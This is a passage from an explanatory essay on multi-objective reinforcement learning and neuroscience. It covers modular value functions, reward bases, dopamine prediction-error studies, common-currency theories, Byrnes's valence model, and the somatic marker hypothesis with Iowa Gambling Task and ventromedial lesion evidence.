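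Any advantage must then come from elsewhere, for example from modules that can ignore most of the state. Laroche and colleagues used Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man with 76 positions in a maze. Seventy-five of them may contain a fruit, so there are 2⁷⁵ possible arrangements of fruit, or about 4 × 10²². A module that deals with a single fruit requires only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there. For traffic, *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly describes learning a separate utility function for each other vehicle or person and combining them, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of participants.

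Harm van Seijen and colleagues found that modules that each learned from their own best next action learned Pac-Boy faster than several standard deep learning agents and reached a better solution. But when Laroche and colleagues later added noise to the game, this method became very unstable. Modules that learned from the arbitrator's choice achieved similar scores and tolerated the noise, although their values are not guaranteed to stabilize when each module sees only part of the state. A third method, in which each module assumes that future moves will be random, never gets stuck but plans poorly. Another version of *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that this third method is inefficient around danger, which makes sense because a player who moved at random near a ghost would often run into it.

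Later in 2017, van Seijen's group extended the approach to the full game of Ms. Pac-Man under the name *Hybrid Reward Architecture*. It is an important early example of an agent with many value functions, but a game score is easy to divide among fruits and ghosts, while human needs don't come with such a list of parts.

The modules in Dulberg and colleagues' experiment probably had the flaw that Russell and Zimdars describe, since deep Q-networks normally learn as if their own best action will be taken next. The agents did well anyway. Reaching a resource did not end the run, so they could visit one corner after another, and the low discount factor limited how much mistaken plans for the distant future affected their choices.

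### Changing the weights without relearning

Separate value functions have another use when an agent's needs change. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, assume that the total reward is a weighted sum of parts, such as food and water, and that each weight mᵢ measures the current need for that part. The agent learns a separate value function Vᵢ for each part from its own prediction error. When it has to act, it combines them using its current weights:

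V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

When the weights change, the total changes immediately. The translator did the same calculation when her doctor told her that meals should count double.

An older method, the *successor representation*, is more flexible than reward bases but uses more memory. For each state, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other state, with later visits discounted. The agent calculates a state's value by multiplying each of these numbers by the reward in the corresponding state and adding the results, so it can work out values for any new reward in the states it knows. In a room of 36 squares, this takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers. Reward bases for three needs take only 36 × 3 = 108, but they work only for new mixtures of those three needs. *Successor features* generalise the successor representation by storing the expected future amounts of chosen features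 instead of state visits. If the features are food, water and warmth, the result is essentially a set of reward bases.

Millidge and colleagues tested these methods in a room with three objects, where only one was valuable at a time. When the valuable object changed, agents with reward bases or the successor representation recovered quickly, while an ordinary agent with one value function had to learn the new values from scratch. The first two still needed some retraining, which Millidge and colleagues attribute to errors in the learned values.

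More basically, retraining can be necessary because each value function describes what happens under the policy the agent followed while learning, and a change in needs usually calls for a different policy. For example, a corridor might lead to a room with bread on the left and water on the right. An agent that has always been hungry when it walked down the corridor has always turned left, so it has learned that the corridor is worth nothing for water. When it becomes thirsty, it cannot learn from new weights alone that the corridor leads to water.

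If the water module had used Q-learning, it could have learned the corridor's true value for a thirsty agent. But then a hungry and thirsty agent with time only to eat or drink would count the value of both, as the translator did with the restaurant and the fountain. Learning from the actual policy gives correct sums for the old needs, and learning from each module's best plan gives correct values for one need at a time, but neither method gives the right value for every mixture of needs.

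An agent could instead have one value function that takes its internal levels as input, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning. Millidge and colleagues object that this greatly increases the number of states. With ten possible levels for each of three needs, the 36 squares become 36,000 combinations of square and need levels. A neural network does not have to learn each combination separately, but it still has to learn from experience how needs affect values, a relationship that reward bases assume from the start.

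That assumption can make the reward inaccurate. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the weight for a need could be proportional to how far its level is below the set point. At (4.5, 1), the translator's weight for food would then be 0.5, and two units of food would be worth +1. The drive formula gave −0.24 because the meal takes her past the set point. A weighted sum also misses how severe thirst makes food less rewarding. It is simple enough to update at once because it leaves out these interactions.

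Animals don't seem to store values that are entirely independent of their needs, either. Millidge and colleagues mention an experiment in which fish preferred a stimulus they had first encountered when hungry to an equally palatable one they had first encountered when full. To account for such effects, the researchers add a version of the model in which an agent learns faster about whatever it currently needs.

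### The salt experiment

The best test of these designs is a rat experiment in Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a pulse of salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, flowed into the rat's mouth through a tube. A second lever with a different sound was followed by a sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The solutions came whether or not the rats pressed the levers. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

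After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the signals of severe sodium deficiency, a condition the rats had never been in. The next day the levers came out without any salt or sugar. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared, although they had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. Their interest in the sugar lever did not rise, and they continued to ignore the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Some days later, after their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

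Suppose a rat's set point for sodium is 5 and the salt pulse adds 3. A rat at 5 overshoots by 3, so its reward is −3. A rat at 1 goes from 4 units short to 1 unit short, so its reward is +3. Homeostatic reinforcement learning correctly predicts that deficient rats will like the taste, as they did later that day. But the rats approached the lever before tasting the salt again. If they had stored only a value of −3 for the lever, they would have needed at least one taste while deficient to correct it. Including the sodium level in the state would not reliably help, because the rats had no earlier experience of low levels to learn from.

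With reward bases, the rat stores its prediction that the lever brings 3 units of salt separately from the weight it gives to salt. If the weight changes from −1 to +1, the lever's value changes from −3 to +3 at once. In Millidge and colleagues' simulation, such an agent reproduced the rats' behavior, while an ordinary agent with one value function kept avoiding the lever.

For this to work, the rat must keep track of salt before it has ever needed it, and its brain must set the right weight in a state it has never been in. Both are plausible for salt, since wild animals often run short of it and evolution could have built in the response. Evolution seems less likely to have supplied a separate value function for finished translations. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain may learn additional reward bases, but their model does not learn them.

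A rat with a single reward could also pass the test if it planned ahead. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their agent that learns which outcome follows each action and calculates how much that outcome would reduce its current drive. Such an agent would predict salt when it saw the lever and work out that salt would now help. The experiment shows that the rats had stored more than how good or bad the lever was, but not that they had a separate value function for each need. Millidge and colleagues accept that planning may play a part. But they point out that even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behavior to their needs, so a simpler mechanism probably exists as well.

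Robinson and Berridge explain the result using *incentive salience*, the pull a cue has on an animal at a given moment. In their account, the brain recomputes this pull each time the animal meets the cue, combining what the animal has learned with its current bodily state. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* had earlier expressed this idea in equations and applied it to salt appetite.

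Keramati and Gutkin argue that such a theory cannot explain the animals that warmed up before their ethanol injections. When the cue appeared, their temperature was still normal, so their current state gave them no reason to produce heat. The same objection applies to reward bases that use only current needs, because the weight on warmth would be zero just when the animal had to start warming up. The basic homeostatic agent learns to warm up in advance, but it has to taste salt before it will approach the lever. To warm up in advance and also approach the lever without tasting salt first, an agent has to remember what each cue predicts and anticipate what it will need when the outcome arrives.

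## Does the brain compute a single reward signal?

The rats at the salt lever remembered more about the lever than how good or bad it was, but an animal can do that and still learn from a single reward signal. Neuroscientists have looked for that signal mostly by recording neurons in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine across much of the forebrain.

### The dopamine prediction error

*Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*, in The Transmitter, recounts the classic evidence, a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague. The paper described dopamine neurons in monkeys learning that a flash of light came before a bit of apple or juice. At first the neurons did not respond to the light and fired faster when the juice arrived. After training, they responded to the light instead of the juice. If no juice followed the light, their firing dipped below its usual rate.

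The prediction error behaves the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Before learning, the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the light has a value of 1. Because the light comes without warning, it produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the expected juice then produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

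Later work made the match more exact. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that monkeys' neurons closely followed the predicted rise and fall of the error during a task with several steps. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* traces part of the calculation to the wiring between the midbrain and the striatum, the forebrain region that receives much of the dopamine. When the researchers steadily stimulated striatal neurons, dopamine activity settled below baseline. The formula predicts this, because a constant value of 1 with a discount of 0.9 gives an error of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

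None of this shows that the reward is a scalar. An animal with separate prediction errors for food, drink and company would have produced the same three patterns in experiments that used only juice. Two other findings supported the idea of a single signal. Most dopamine neurons responded alike in early, simple experiments, and a single neuron can branch through about a cubic millimetre of striatum, which suits sending one signal widely better than sending separate signals to specific targets.

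### Many pieces of one prediction

In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and their colleagues published recordings in which dopamine neurons responded to different things as mice ran down a virtual corridor. The corridor had towers on both sides, and the mice received water if they then turned towards the side with more towers. During the run, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, and others to the direction it faced or to towers on one side. The neurons responded much more alike when the water came.

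Daw, Witten and their colleagues later proposed a model that keeps the prediction error but divides it among neurons. The value of a situation is a sum of contributions from its features, and each neuron computes the error for its own feature plus an equal share of the reward. Suppose there are only two features and water is worth 1. The mouse's position contributes 0.2 to the value and the lead in towers contributes 0.4. One more tower on the leading side raises these to 0.25 and 0.6, and both fall to 0 when the trial ends. Without discounting, the errors are:

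| Event | Position neuron | Tower neuron | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another tower on the leading side | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Trial ends with water | +0.25 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Trial ends without water | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.85 |

The two neurons respond differently in the corridor, but their responses always sum to the ordinary prediction error. Getting water instead of nothing adds 0.5 to each response, so the neurons look similar at that moment.

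The researchers checked this against recordings of 303 neurons. The neurons that responded to towers responded much more strongly to a tower on the side that was already ahead than to one on the side that was behind. A tower on the leading side made a correct choice more likely. A neuron that merely detected towers on the left would have responded equally to all of them. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist who favors a different theory, told The Transmitter that the model fits the data only qualitatively. Even if the model is right, it describes a prediction for a single objective, split into many pieces. The mice were working for water, and every neuron received a share of the same reward.

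In 2020, a team from DeepMind and Harvard published a distributional theory of dopamine, which also concerns a single objective. Suppose a cue leads to either ten drops of juice or none, with equal chances. A neuron that responds equally strongly to good and bad surprises learns to predict 5 drops. One that responds three times as strongly to good surprises learns to predict 7.5, because a good surprise of 2.5, counted three times, balances a bad surprise of 7.5. A neuron with the opposite bias learns to predict 2.5. If five drops then arrive, the error is negative in the optimistic neuron and positive in the pessimistic one.

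The team found this pattern in mice, where the same small reward raised the firing of some dopamine neurons and lowered that of others. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in part of the primate cortex, though the theory does not explain all the variety there. With such a code, the translator could know that a restaurant is either excellent or terrible, and avoid it if she dislikes risk. But every number in the code is about dinner, so she couldn't use it to judge how much dinner matters compared with work.

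Neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained mice to associate four smells with water that came after delays of 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the smell for the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew. The researchers also recorded 43 of the neurons in a virtual-track task, and the discounts they inferred in the two tasks were moderately correlated (0.45), so how steeply a neuron discounts seems to depend partly on the neuron itself. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* finds different time horizons in different parts of the striatum.

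Using several discount factors lets an animal separate the size of a reward from its delay. With a factor of 0.5 per second, two drops after one second and four drops after two seconds are both worth 1. With a factor of 0.8, they are worth 1.6 and 2.56, so the two values together identify which reward is coming.

This is still one objective, because all the neurons are predicting the same water. But it could violate the fifth axiom of the Markov Reward Theorem. Suppose an animal values each reward by averaging two estimates, one discounted by a factor of 0.5 per step and the other by 0.9. Five drops after one step are worth 3.5 and six drops after two steps are worth 3.18, so it chooses the five. If both rewards come nine steps later, they are worth about 0.87 and 0.94, so it chooses the six. Adding the same wait to both rewards has reversed its preference, which the axiom forbids. It is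 unclear whether mice choose this way. Masset and colleagues found no correlation between the neurons' discounts and how the mice licked in anticipation of water.

*Many Possible Futures* (Champalimaud Foundation, 2025) describes work by Margarida Sousa, Joe Paton and colleagues on both the size and the delay of rewards. The dopamine neurons they studied varied in patience and optimism, and together encoded a map of how large a reward might be and when it might arrive. Simulated agents with such a map adapted quickly when their needs changed. A hungry agent can give more weight to small, quick rewards, and a full one can wait for something better, without relearning the map.

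That brings the theory closer to handling conflicting needs, but the map's two dimensions are size and time, with none for food versus water. To switch from preferring a food cue to preferring a water cue, an agent would need separate maps for food and water, or some other record of which reward each cue predicts.

### Signals for different rewards

Evidence for separate objectives would have to show that different rewards produce prediction errors in different neurons. Millidge and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that some dopamine neurons signal prediction errors about one type of reward more strongly than errors about another. They also cite a study in which food and water delivered directly to the stomach raised the activity of different groups of dopamine neurons.

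Some dopamine neurons respond to a change in the kind of reward even when the amount stays the same. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the neurons fired more after a change in either the number or the flavor of the drops a rat expected. An animal needs this kind of information to revise a cue's value when its needs change, but a prediction about flavor isn't a goal, since the rat may not care which flavor it gets.

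Threat signals may be better evidence of a separate objective than signals that divide up one prediction about water. The Transmitter describes dopamine signals at the tail end of the striatum that respond to threats but not to rewards, and seem to teach mice what to avoid. But a mouse that sees food near a predator still has to weigh the food against the danger, and the recordings don't show whether it does this by converting both into one number.

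An experiment with songbirds suggests that different goals may share one dopamine signal. Male zebra finches and other songbirds use dopamine signals to correct errors in their singing, and thirsty birds also show a dopamine response to water. Jesse Goldberg and colleagues offered male birds water while a potential mate was responding to their song. Their dopamine neurons stopped responding to the water and the song, and responded to the female's call instead. A single reward that includes different things in different situations could produce this result, but so could separate objectives that take turns.

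Many disputes about dopamine concern how animals learn rather than how many objectives they have. Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues propose that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. The standard model predicts that the dopamine response to repeated, unexpected sugar will shrink, but their theory predicts that it will grow, and they found that it did. Paton answers that other versions of the standard model can explain most of Namboodiri's data. Dudman thinks dopamine instead sets how fast an animal learns. If Namboodiri or Dudman is right, the standard model is wrong, but animals might still have only one overall objective.

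### A common currency for choices

Animals have to choose between different kinds of things. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this by valuing every option on one scale, called a *common currency*. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher, prominent defenders of this view, give a central role to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. Activity there and in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex rises and falls with how much a person or monkey seems to want what is on offer.

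Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can compute economic values but doubt that it normally does. By "value" they mean the worth of a single item, which in reinforcement learning corresponds to the reward, not the value function. They point out that nobody needs to assign values to an orange and a car to choose between them, because a thirsty person wants the orange and a person with somewhere to go wants the car. Honeybees choose a nest site without any bee working out what it is worth. Sites vary in about 20 ways, each scout checks three or four of them badly, and support then builds for competing sites until one wins.

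The neural evidence for a common currency is also open to other interpretations. In the experiment that first reported value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the response to a reward was low when the alternative was better and high when it was worse. That looks like the result of a comparison, whereas a common currency should supply the values being compared. In a later study, researchers could tell from a monkey's brain activity which of four amounts of juice was on offer, but the neurons might have been encoding four different pictures rather than four points on a scale. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, in which two offers of 0.05 ml shown together should produce the same pattern of activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tried it. Even a positive result would apply only to juice, so a test of the common currency should also compare amounts of food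 and water that the monkey finds equally attractive.

They propose instead that animals learn a policy directly. In an *actor-critic* method, the critic learns the value of each situation and uses it to compute prediction errors, while the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to positive errors. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to choose them. Treating these tendencies as values would make the fourth action look worthless, although it brings as much juice as the third.

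One human experiment fits this account. People learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. Later they had to choose between the option that had won less often in the first pair and the one that had lost less often in the second, and they tended to pick the one that lost. They should have picked the one that sometimes won if they had learned how good each option was. Their mistake makes sense if they had learned only what to choose within each pair, or if people value an outcome relative to what they expect in its context. The result therefore does not rule out that people learn values.

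Even the actor-critic method uses a single reward, though. The critic adds up future rewards, and Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency at this step. Their evidence suggests that the brain doesn't consult a common scale when it chooses, but it doesn't count against the brain learning from a single reward. Conversely, finding a common currency in the brain wouldn't show that the brain learned from a single reward. An animal with a separate value function for each need might add up their values before acting, which would give its brain a common currency even though no single reward had trained it.

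### Byrnes's model of valence

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that might work like brains, has proposed a model in which many innate drives feed one main signal. His *Two subsystems* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, includes the cortex and striatum, and learns everything from scratch. The Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that develop under genetic control. These circuits track such things as thirst, salt and, in rodents at least, how many days it has been since the animal last felt a companion's touch.

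In this model, the brain considers one thought at a time, such as "I'll go to the restaurant". A signal called *valence* controls what happens to it. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and may lead to action. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another. Valence combines a guess from a learned value function with a signal from the innate circuits, roughly as a weighted average:

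valence = (1 − k) × learned guess + k × innate signal

The innate circuits also set k, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the translator is thirsty and sips some water, but her learned guess for this is only 0.1. Her brainstem can detect both the thirst and the water, so the innate signal might be 1 and k might be 0.9. The valence is then 0.91, and the guess moves towards it. Byrnes calls this "override mode", when k is close to 1, because the innate circuits correct the value function directly.

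When she puzzles over a sentence, those circuits have no information about Portuguese grammar, so k is close to 0 and the valence is just the guess. If an idea with a guess of 0.3 leads to one with a guess of 0.6, the first guess moves towards 0.6. This is standard prediction-error learning with zero reward and no discounting. Her interest in a clever phrase can therefore come from a chain of learned guesses, and ultimately from innate drives, including social ones such as a desire for approval.

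Other dopamine signals have different jobs. *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* suggests that some of them each supply the correct answer for one particular output, so 47 signals could train 47 separate predictors. One predictor might learn when to salivate and another when to tense up. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* also proposes learning loops with their own narrow rewards, which could help with tasks such as moving smoothly. In this model, the threat signals at the tail of the striatum could train a predictor of danger, and the innate circuits would take its output into account when setting the valence. Even with these separate signals, the animal would still have one main reward system.

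The model explains a lot, but it rests more on arguments about what a brain would need than on direct tests. Byrnes now considers practically all the neuroanatomy in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* at least partly wrong, but still defends its arguments for several learning signals.

Even if the brain computes a single number for each thought, it might have no stable number for each option, because valence belongs to thoughts and not to actions. The translator could think of the same evening as "I'll finish what I promised my client" or "I'll sit here hungry for another hour", and the first thought may have a positive valence and the second a negative one. She could change her mind each time her attention shifted, and could even make circular choices like those Tversky looked for.

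### Telling one signal from several objectives

Ordinary choices will rarely distinguish Byrnes's model from one with separate objectives, because an animal that sums separate value functions before acting can behave just like one with a single value function for the total.

Learning experiments can rule out the simplest single-signal theory. Suppose a hungry and thirsty animal knows that a light brings food worth 1. The experimenter then adds a tone to the light and replaces the food with water worth 1. A single prediction error would be 1 − 1 = 0, so the animal should learn nothing about the tone. Separate errors would be −1 for food and +1 for water, so it should learn that the tone predicts water. Some conditioning experiments suggest that one outcome can substitute for another in this way, which favors a shared error. But if the animal did learn about the tone, that wouldn't refute Byrnes,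 because one of his separate predictors could learn that the tone comes before the taste of water.

His model's more distinctive prediction is that, after the needs are combined, a shared signal keeps a plan going whether the plan is about food, water or company. Artificially raising that signal should make the animal more likely to carry out whatever plan it was considering. If the animal had separate objectives and no shared signal, raising the signal for food should favor plans about food and not affect other plans.

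An experiment with a coin toss could provide evidence against any single-reward model, including Byrnes's. Suppose an animal is equally hungry and thirsty each morning and can choose once a day between food, water and a coin toss that gives it one or the other. As with the translator's coin toss between work and friends, no single reward can make the animal prefer the toss to both food and water once it has learned the value of all three options. An animal that reliably preferred the toss would be pursuing something like a balance between its average food and average water. The experimenter would have to restore the same hunger and thirst every morning, because an animal with one reward could otherwise benefit from variety, and check that the animal did not just enjoy gambling.

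## Do emotions act as a value function in human decisions?

When people imagine an evening of work or a meal with friends, they notice a feeling such as keenness, guilt or unease rather than a number, often before they have reasoned about it. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever suggested that such feelings do for people roughly what a value function does for a learning agent.

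Sutskever had read about a man who stopped feeling emotions after a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought the closest thing to emotion in machine learning should be "some kind of a value function thing", though he doubted there was a great analogy. Later he made the weaker claim that emotions modulate the human value function in a way that evolution has hard-coded. If emotions only adjust the value function, someone without them should still be able to forecast how well things will turn out, but less reliably, whereas if emotions are the value function, that person should be unable to make such forecasts.

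Sutskever was talking about training when he said that an agent can manage without a value function, only more slowly. The man in the story had already had decades to learn how to choose socks. An actor-critic agent that loses its critic after training still has its policy, so it acts as before but stops improving. The man must therefore have lost something that people use while they are choosing. His financial decisions were also bad, not just slow. If the story is accurate, it supports the idea that people consult value estimates when they choose, but it provides little evidence about how much a critic would speed up the training of an AI system.

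### The patient behind the story

Sutskever didn't name the man, but the description closely matches EVR, also known as Elliot, whose case Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published in 1985. EVR was a successful accountant with a family. When he was 35, surgery to remove a brain tumour left him with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. Levy and Glimcher think this area is central to valuing options on a common scale.

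Schneider and Koenigs report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that after the operation he did as well as other people, or better, on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence and attention. But he lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, and his marriage ended. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023) reports that, against the advice of family and friends, he put all his savings into a home-building business with a man who had been fired from his previous job, and went bankrupt.

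He was also indecisive. *Two Myths About Somatic Markers* quotes Eslinger and Damasio's description of how he needed about two hours to get ready for work and could spend hours deciding where to eat. He compared the restaurants' seating plans, menus and management, drove to each one to see how busy it was, and still couldn't choose.

The popular story leaves out evidence that doesn't fit it. EVR could be rash as well as slow, as his business venture shows. He also answered hypothetical dilemmas without hesitation, and the examiners found his answers sensible. In one dilemma, a castaway had killed his companion for food, and a psychiatrist later refused to treat him for nightmares. EVR said the psychiatrist was wrong, because a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not to judge whether they deserve it. Eslinger and Damasio also noted that he rarely started anything spontaneously, even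 washing or eating.

It is also misleading to say that EVR had no emotions. Damasio described a general lack of feeling, but his group found a more mixed pattern when they showed pictures of car crashes and nudes to patients with this kind of damage. The patients' skin showed no emotional response when they looked in silence, but it responded normally when they described the pictures aloud. Schneider and Koenigs report similar conflicts among later studies. In one, patients said that their negative feelings had become much weaker, while in another, patients reacted normally when researchers put them in different moods. Even if EVR's emotions were blunted, the injury could have damaged his emotions and his decision-making separately.

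### Somatic markers

Damasio thought the loss of emotion did cause the bad decisions, and proposed the *somatic marker hypothesis* to explain how. Suppose the translator once worked for a client who never paid. The experience links the idea of that client with an unpleasant bodily reaction. When the client offers her another job, the reaction returns and makes her reluctant to accept before she has worked out the likely profit. A good experience would have created a positive marker that attracted her to the job. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) explains that the brain can also simulate the reaction without involving the body, and that a marker may work without the person noticing it. Markers narrow a large set of options to a few promising ones, which the person can then examine carefully.

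On this account, a somatic marker is much like a learned value estimate that a person experiences as a feeling. Without markers, EVR would have had to compare restaurants by explicit calculation, which might never end.

Linquist and Bartol count 38 versions of the somatic marker hypothesis in the writings of Damasio and his colleagues. They list six steps before a person acts in which markers might play a role, such as noticing that a decision is needed, generating options or ranking them. Markers might make each step faster, more accurate or both, which gives 18 possibilities. They might also supply the motivation to carry out a decision, which makes 19. In each case, markers could be either necessary or merely helpful, which doubles the total to 38.

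Some of these jobs, such as ranking options, resemble what a value function does, but others, such as noticing that a decision is due, do not. EVR evaluated options well in the laboratory, so Linquist and Bartol think his problem lay in noticing when a decision was due or in acting on what he decided. That would explain why he did so little spontaneously. But his answers about the psychiatrist had no consequences for him. He also might have reached them by applying familiar moral rules, whereas choosing a restaurant requires a person to work out what they want.

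### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's laboratory designed a card game to reproduce such patients' difficulties. Players start with $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. They don't know the payoffs or when the game will end.

| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
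| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

According to Dunn and colleagues' summary, 44 healthy people in the first study gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with damage that included the ventromedial area continued to prefer A and B. EVR played several times and never learned to avoid the bad decks.

A second study measured *skin conductance*, which rises when a person sweats slightly under emotional arousal. Seven patients and 12 healthy people all reacted after winning or losing. Only the healthy people also began to react before they drew a card, and they reacted more strongly when they were about to draw from a bad deck. This is the best evidence for Sutskever's analogy, because the patients still responded to rewards but seemed to no longer anticipate them emotionally.

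In a 1997 study, researchers repeatedly interrupted the game to ask players what they thought was going on. They reported that healthy players began to favor the good decks before they could explain why. About 30% of them never worked out the game but still played normally. Half of the six patients worked it out but continued to play badly.

### Did the players already know?

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions in the 1997 study were too vague. The researchers had asked players to tell them all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland put the same questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The second group rated each deck and estimated its gains, how often it produced a loss and how large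 the losses were. For example, a player who said that deck C paid $50 a card and took back $50 on five cards in ten implied an average net gain of $25 a card.

At every stage, most of the students who answered the questionnaire could identify a deck that had done well for them so far. They reported this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it. Nearly all who chose well could also give estimates that justified the choice, so unconscious feelings weren't needed to explain it. But Maia and McClelland didn't measure skin conductance, so they couldn't show that knowledge came before the bodily reaction.

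Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their theory is about emotion, whether or not people are aware of it. They asked why patients who knew which decks were bad still chose them, and why this knowledge didn't produce a skin response. These are good questions, but Dunn and colleagues think the reply retreats from earlier claims about unconscious markers and makes the theory hard to distinguish from its rivals.

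In a rejoinder, Maia and McClelland (2005) argued that skin responses to the two kinds of deck in the 1997 study didn't differ significantly before about the 50th card. By that card, at least 80% of the students in their own study knew that the $50 decks were the good ones, so the skin responses could have been a result of what players knew.

The skin responses may not even indicate which decks are bad. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which the good decks had the larger gains and losses. Players still learned to prefer the good decks, but their skin responded more strongly before they drew from those decks. That suggests the response tracks how much is at stake. Damasio's group correctly answered that markers can be positive too, but then a strong response doesn't show whether a person expects a good or a bad result. In another study, 96 students played a version of the game,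 and only the best-performing third had different skin responses to good and bad decks. The middle third learned the game without this difference.

### Trouble changing a value

The patients' failure may have a simpler explanation. The cards are in a fixed order, and the $100 decks do better at first, so players have to learn that these decks are good and then change their minds. A learner without a body can have the same difficulty. Suppose deck B pays $100 eight times, and then a card brings a net loss of $1,150. An estimate that starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each result reaches about $57 and then drops to −$64, so the learner avoids the deck. If the estimate moves only a fiftieth of the way after a loss, it drops to $33, and the deck still looks good.

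Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this idea by shuffling the cards so that the $100 decks had no early advantage. Maia and McClelland report that patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. If the patients could not choose well without somatic markers, they should have struggled with the shuffled decks too.

Bechara and colleagues replied that changing a learned choice requires an emotional "stop" signal, which is itself a somatic marker. They added that patients leave a bad deck after a loss but return to it sooner than other people. Both observations are compatible with poor updating of values. *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that patients with this damage have fairly consistent trouble when a good option turns bad, but not when each option always brings the same reward. Patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes can also fail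 the gambling task. Still, researchers who mapped the injuries of 344 patients found that poor performance was most strongly associated with ventromedial damage.

An experiment with food separates feelings from choices more directly. In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, patients with ventromedial damage learned which actions produced which foods and then ate one of the foods until they were full. Their ratings of its pleasantness fell, much as other people's did, but they kept choosing the action that produced it, unlike the rats at the salt lever, which changed their behavior as soon as their needs changed. A broken link between current feelings and the values that guide choice explains this result, whereas a loss of emotion does not.

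### Inconsistent choices and better bets

If this part of the brain holds a person's values, damage to it should make choices inconsistent. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, using a rule from economics called the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Suppose noodles cost $2 and tea costs $1, and the translator spends $7 on three bowls and one cup when she could have had one bowl and three cups for $5. The next day the prices swap, and she spends $7 on one bowl and three cups when three bowls and one cup would have cost $5. Her choices break the rule, and if she always prefers more food and drink to less, no fixed utility function fits both. Camille and colleagues found that people with ventromedial damage were more likely to break the rule.

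But people can also violate transitivity if their preferences waver from one choice to the next. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) allowed for this by using methods that Regenwetter and colleagues had developed for data like Tversky's. Thirteen patients with ventromedial damage chose between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles, making each of ten choices in every category 15 times. Only about 5% of all possible choice patterns would have fit a mixture of transitive rankings, but none of the patients' results differed significantly from such a mixture in any category, although a few healthy people's did.

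In a separate set of single choices, about 10% of the choices made by patients with ventromedial damage were circular, compared with 9% for patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 6% for healthy people. Yu and colleagues conclude that the ventromedial area makes preferences more stable, but that people can have transitive preferences without it. The patients with ventromedial damage behaved as if their value estimates were noisier.

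The patients weren't slow, either. When they chose an option they usually ranked lower, they took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for healthy people. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava et al., 2012) makes the same point. EVR's hours of deliberation are therefore not typical of how such patients make simple choices.

A patient known as MJ, who had ventromedial damage on both sides, is further evidence against the popular story. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, asked him to choose repeatedly between two colours and then bet on his choice. Each colour had either a 30% or a 70% chance of winning, and the chances changed without warning. MJ won £114, more than any of the other 49 participants. Healthy people won about £14 on average.

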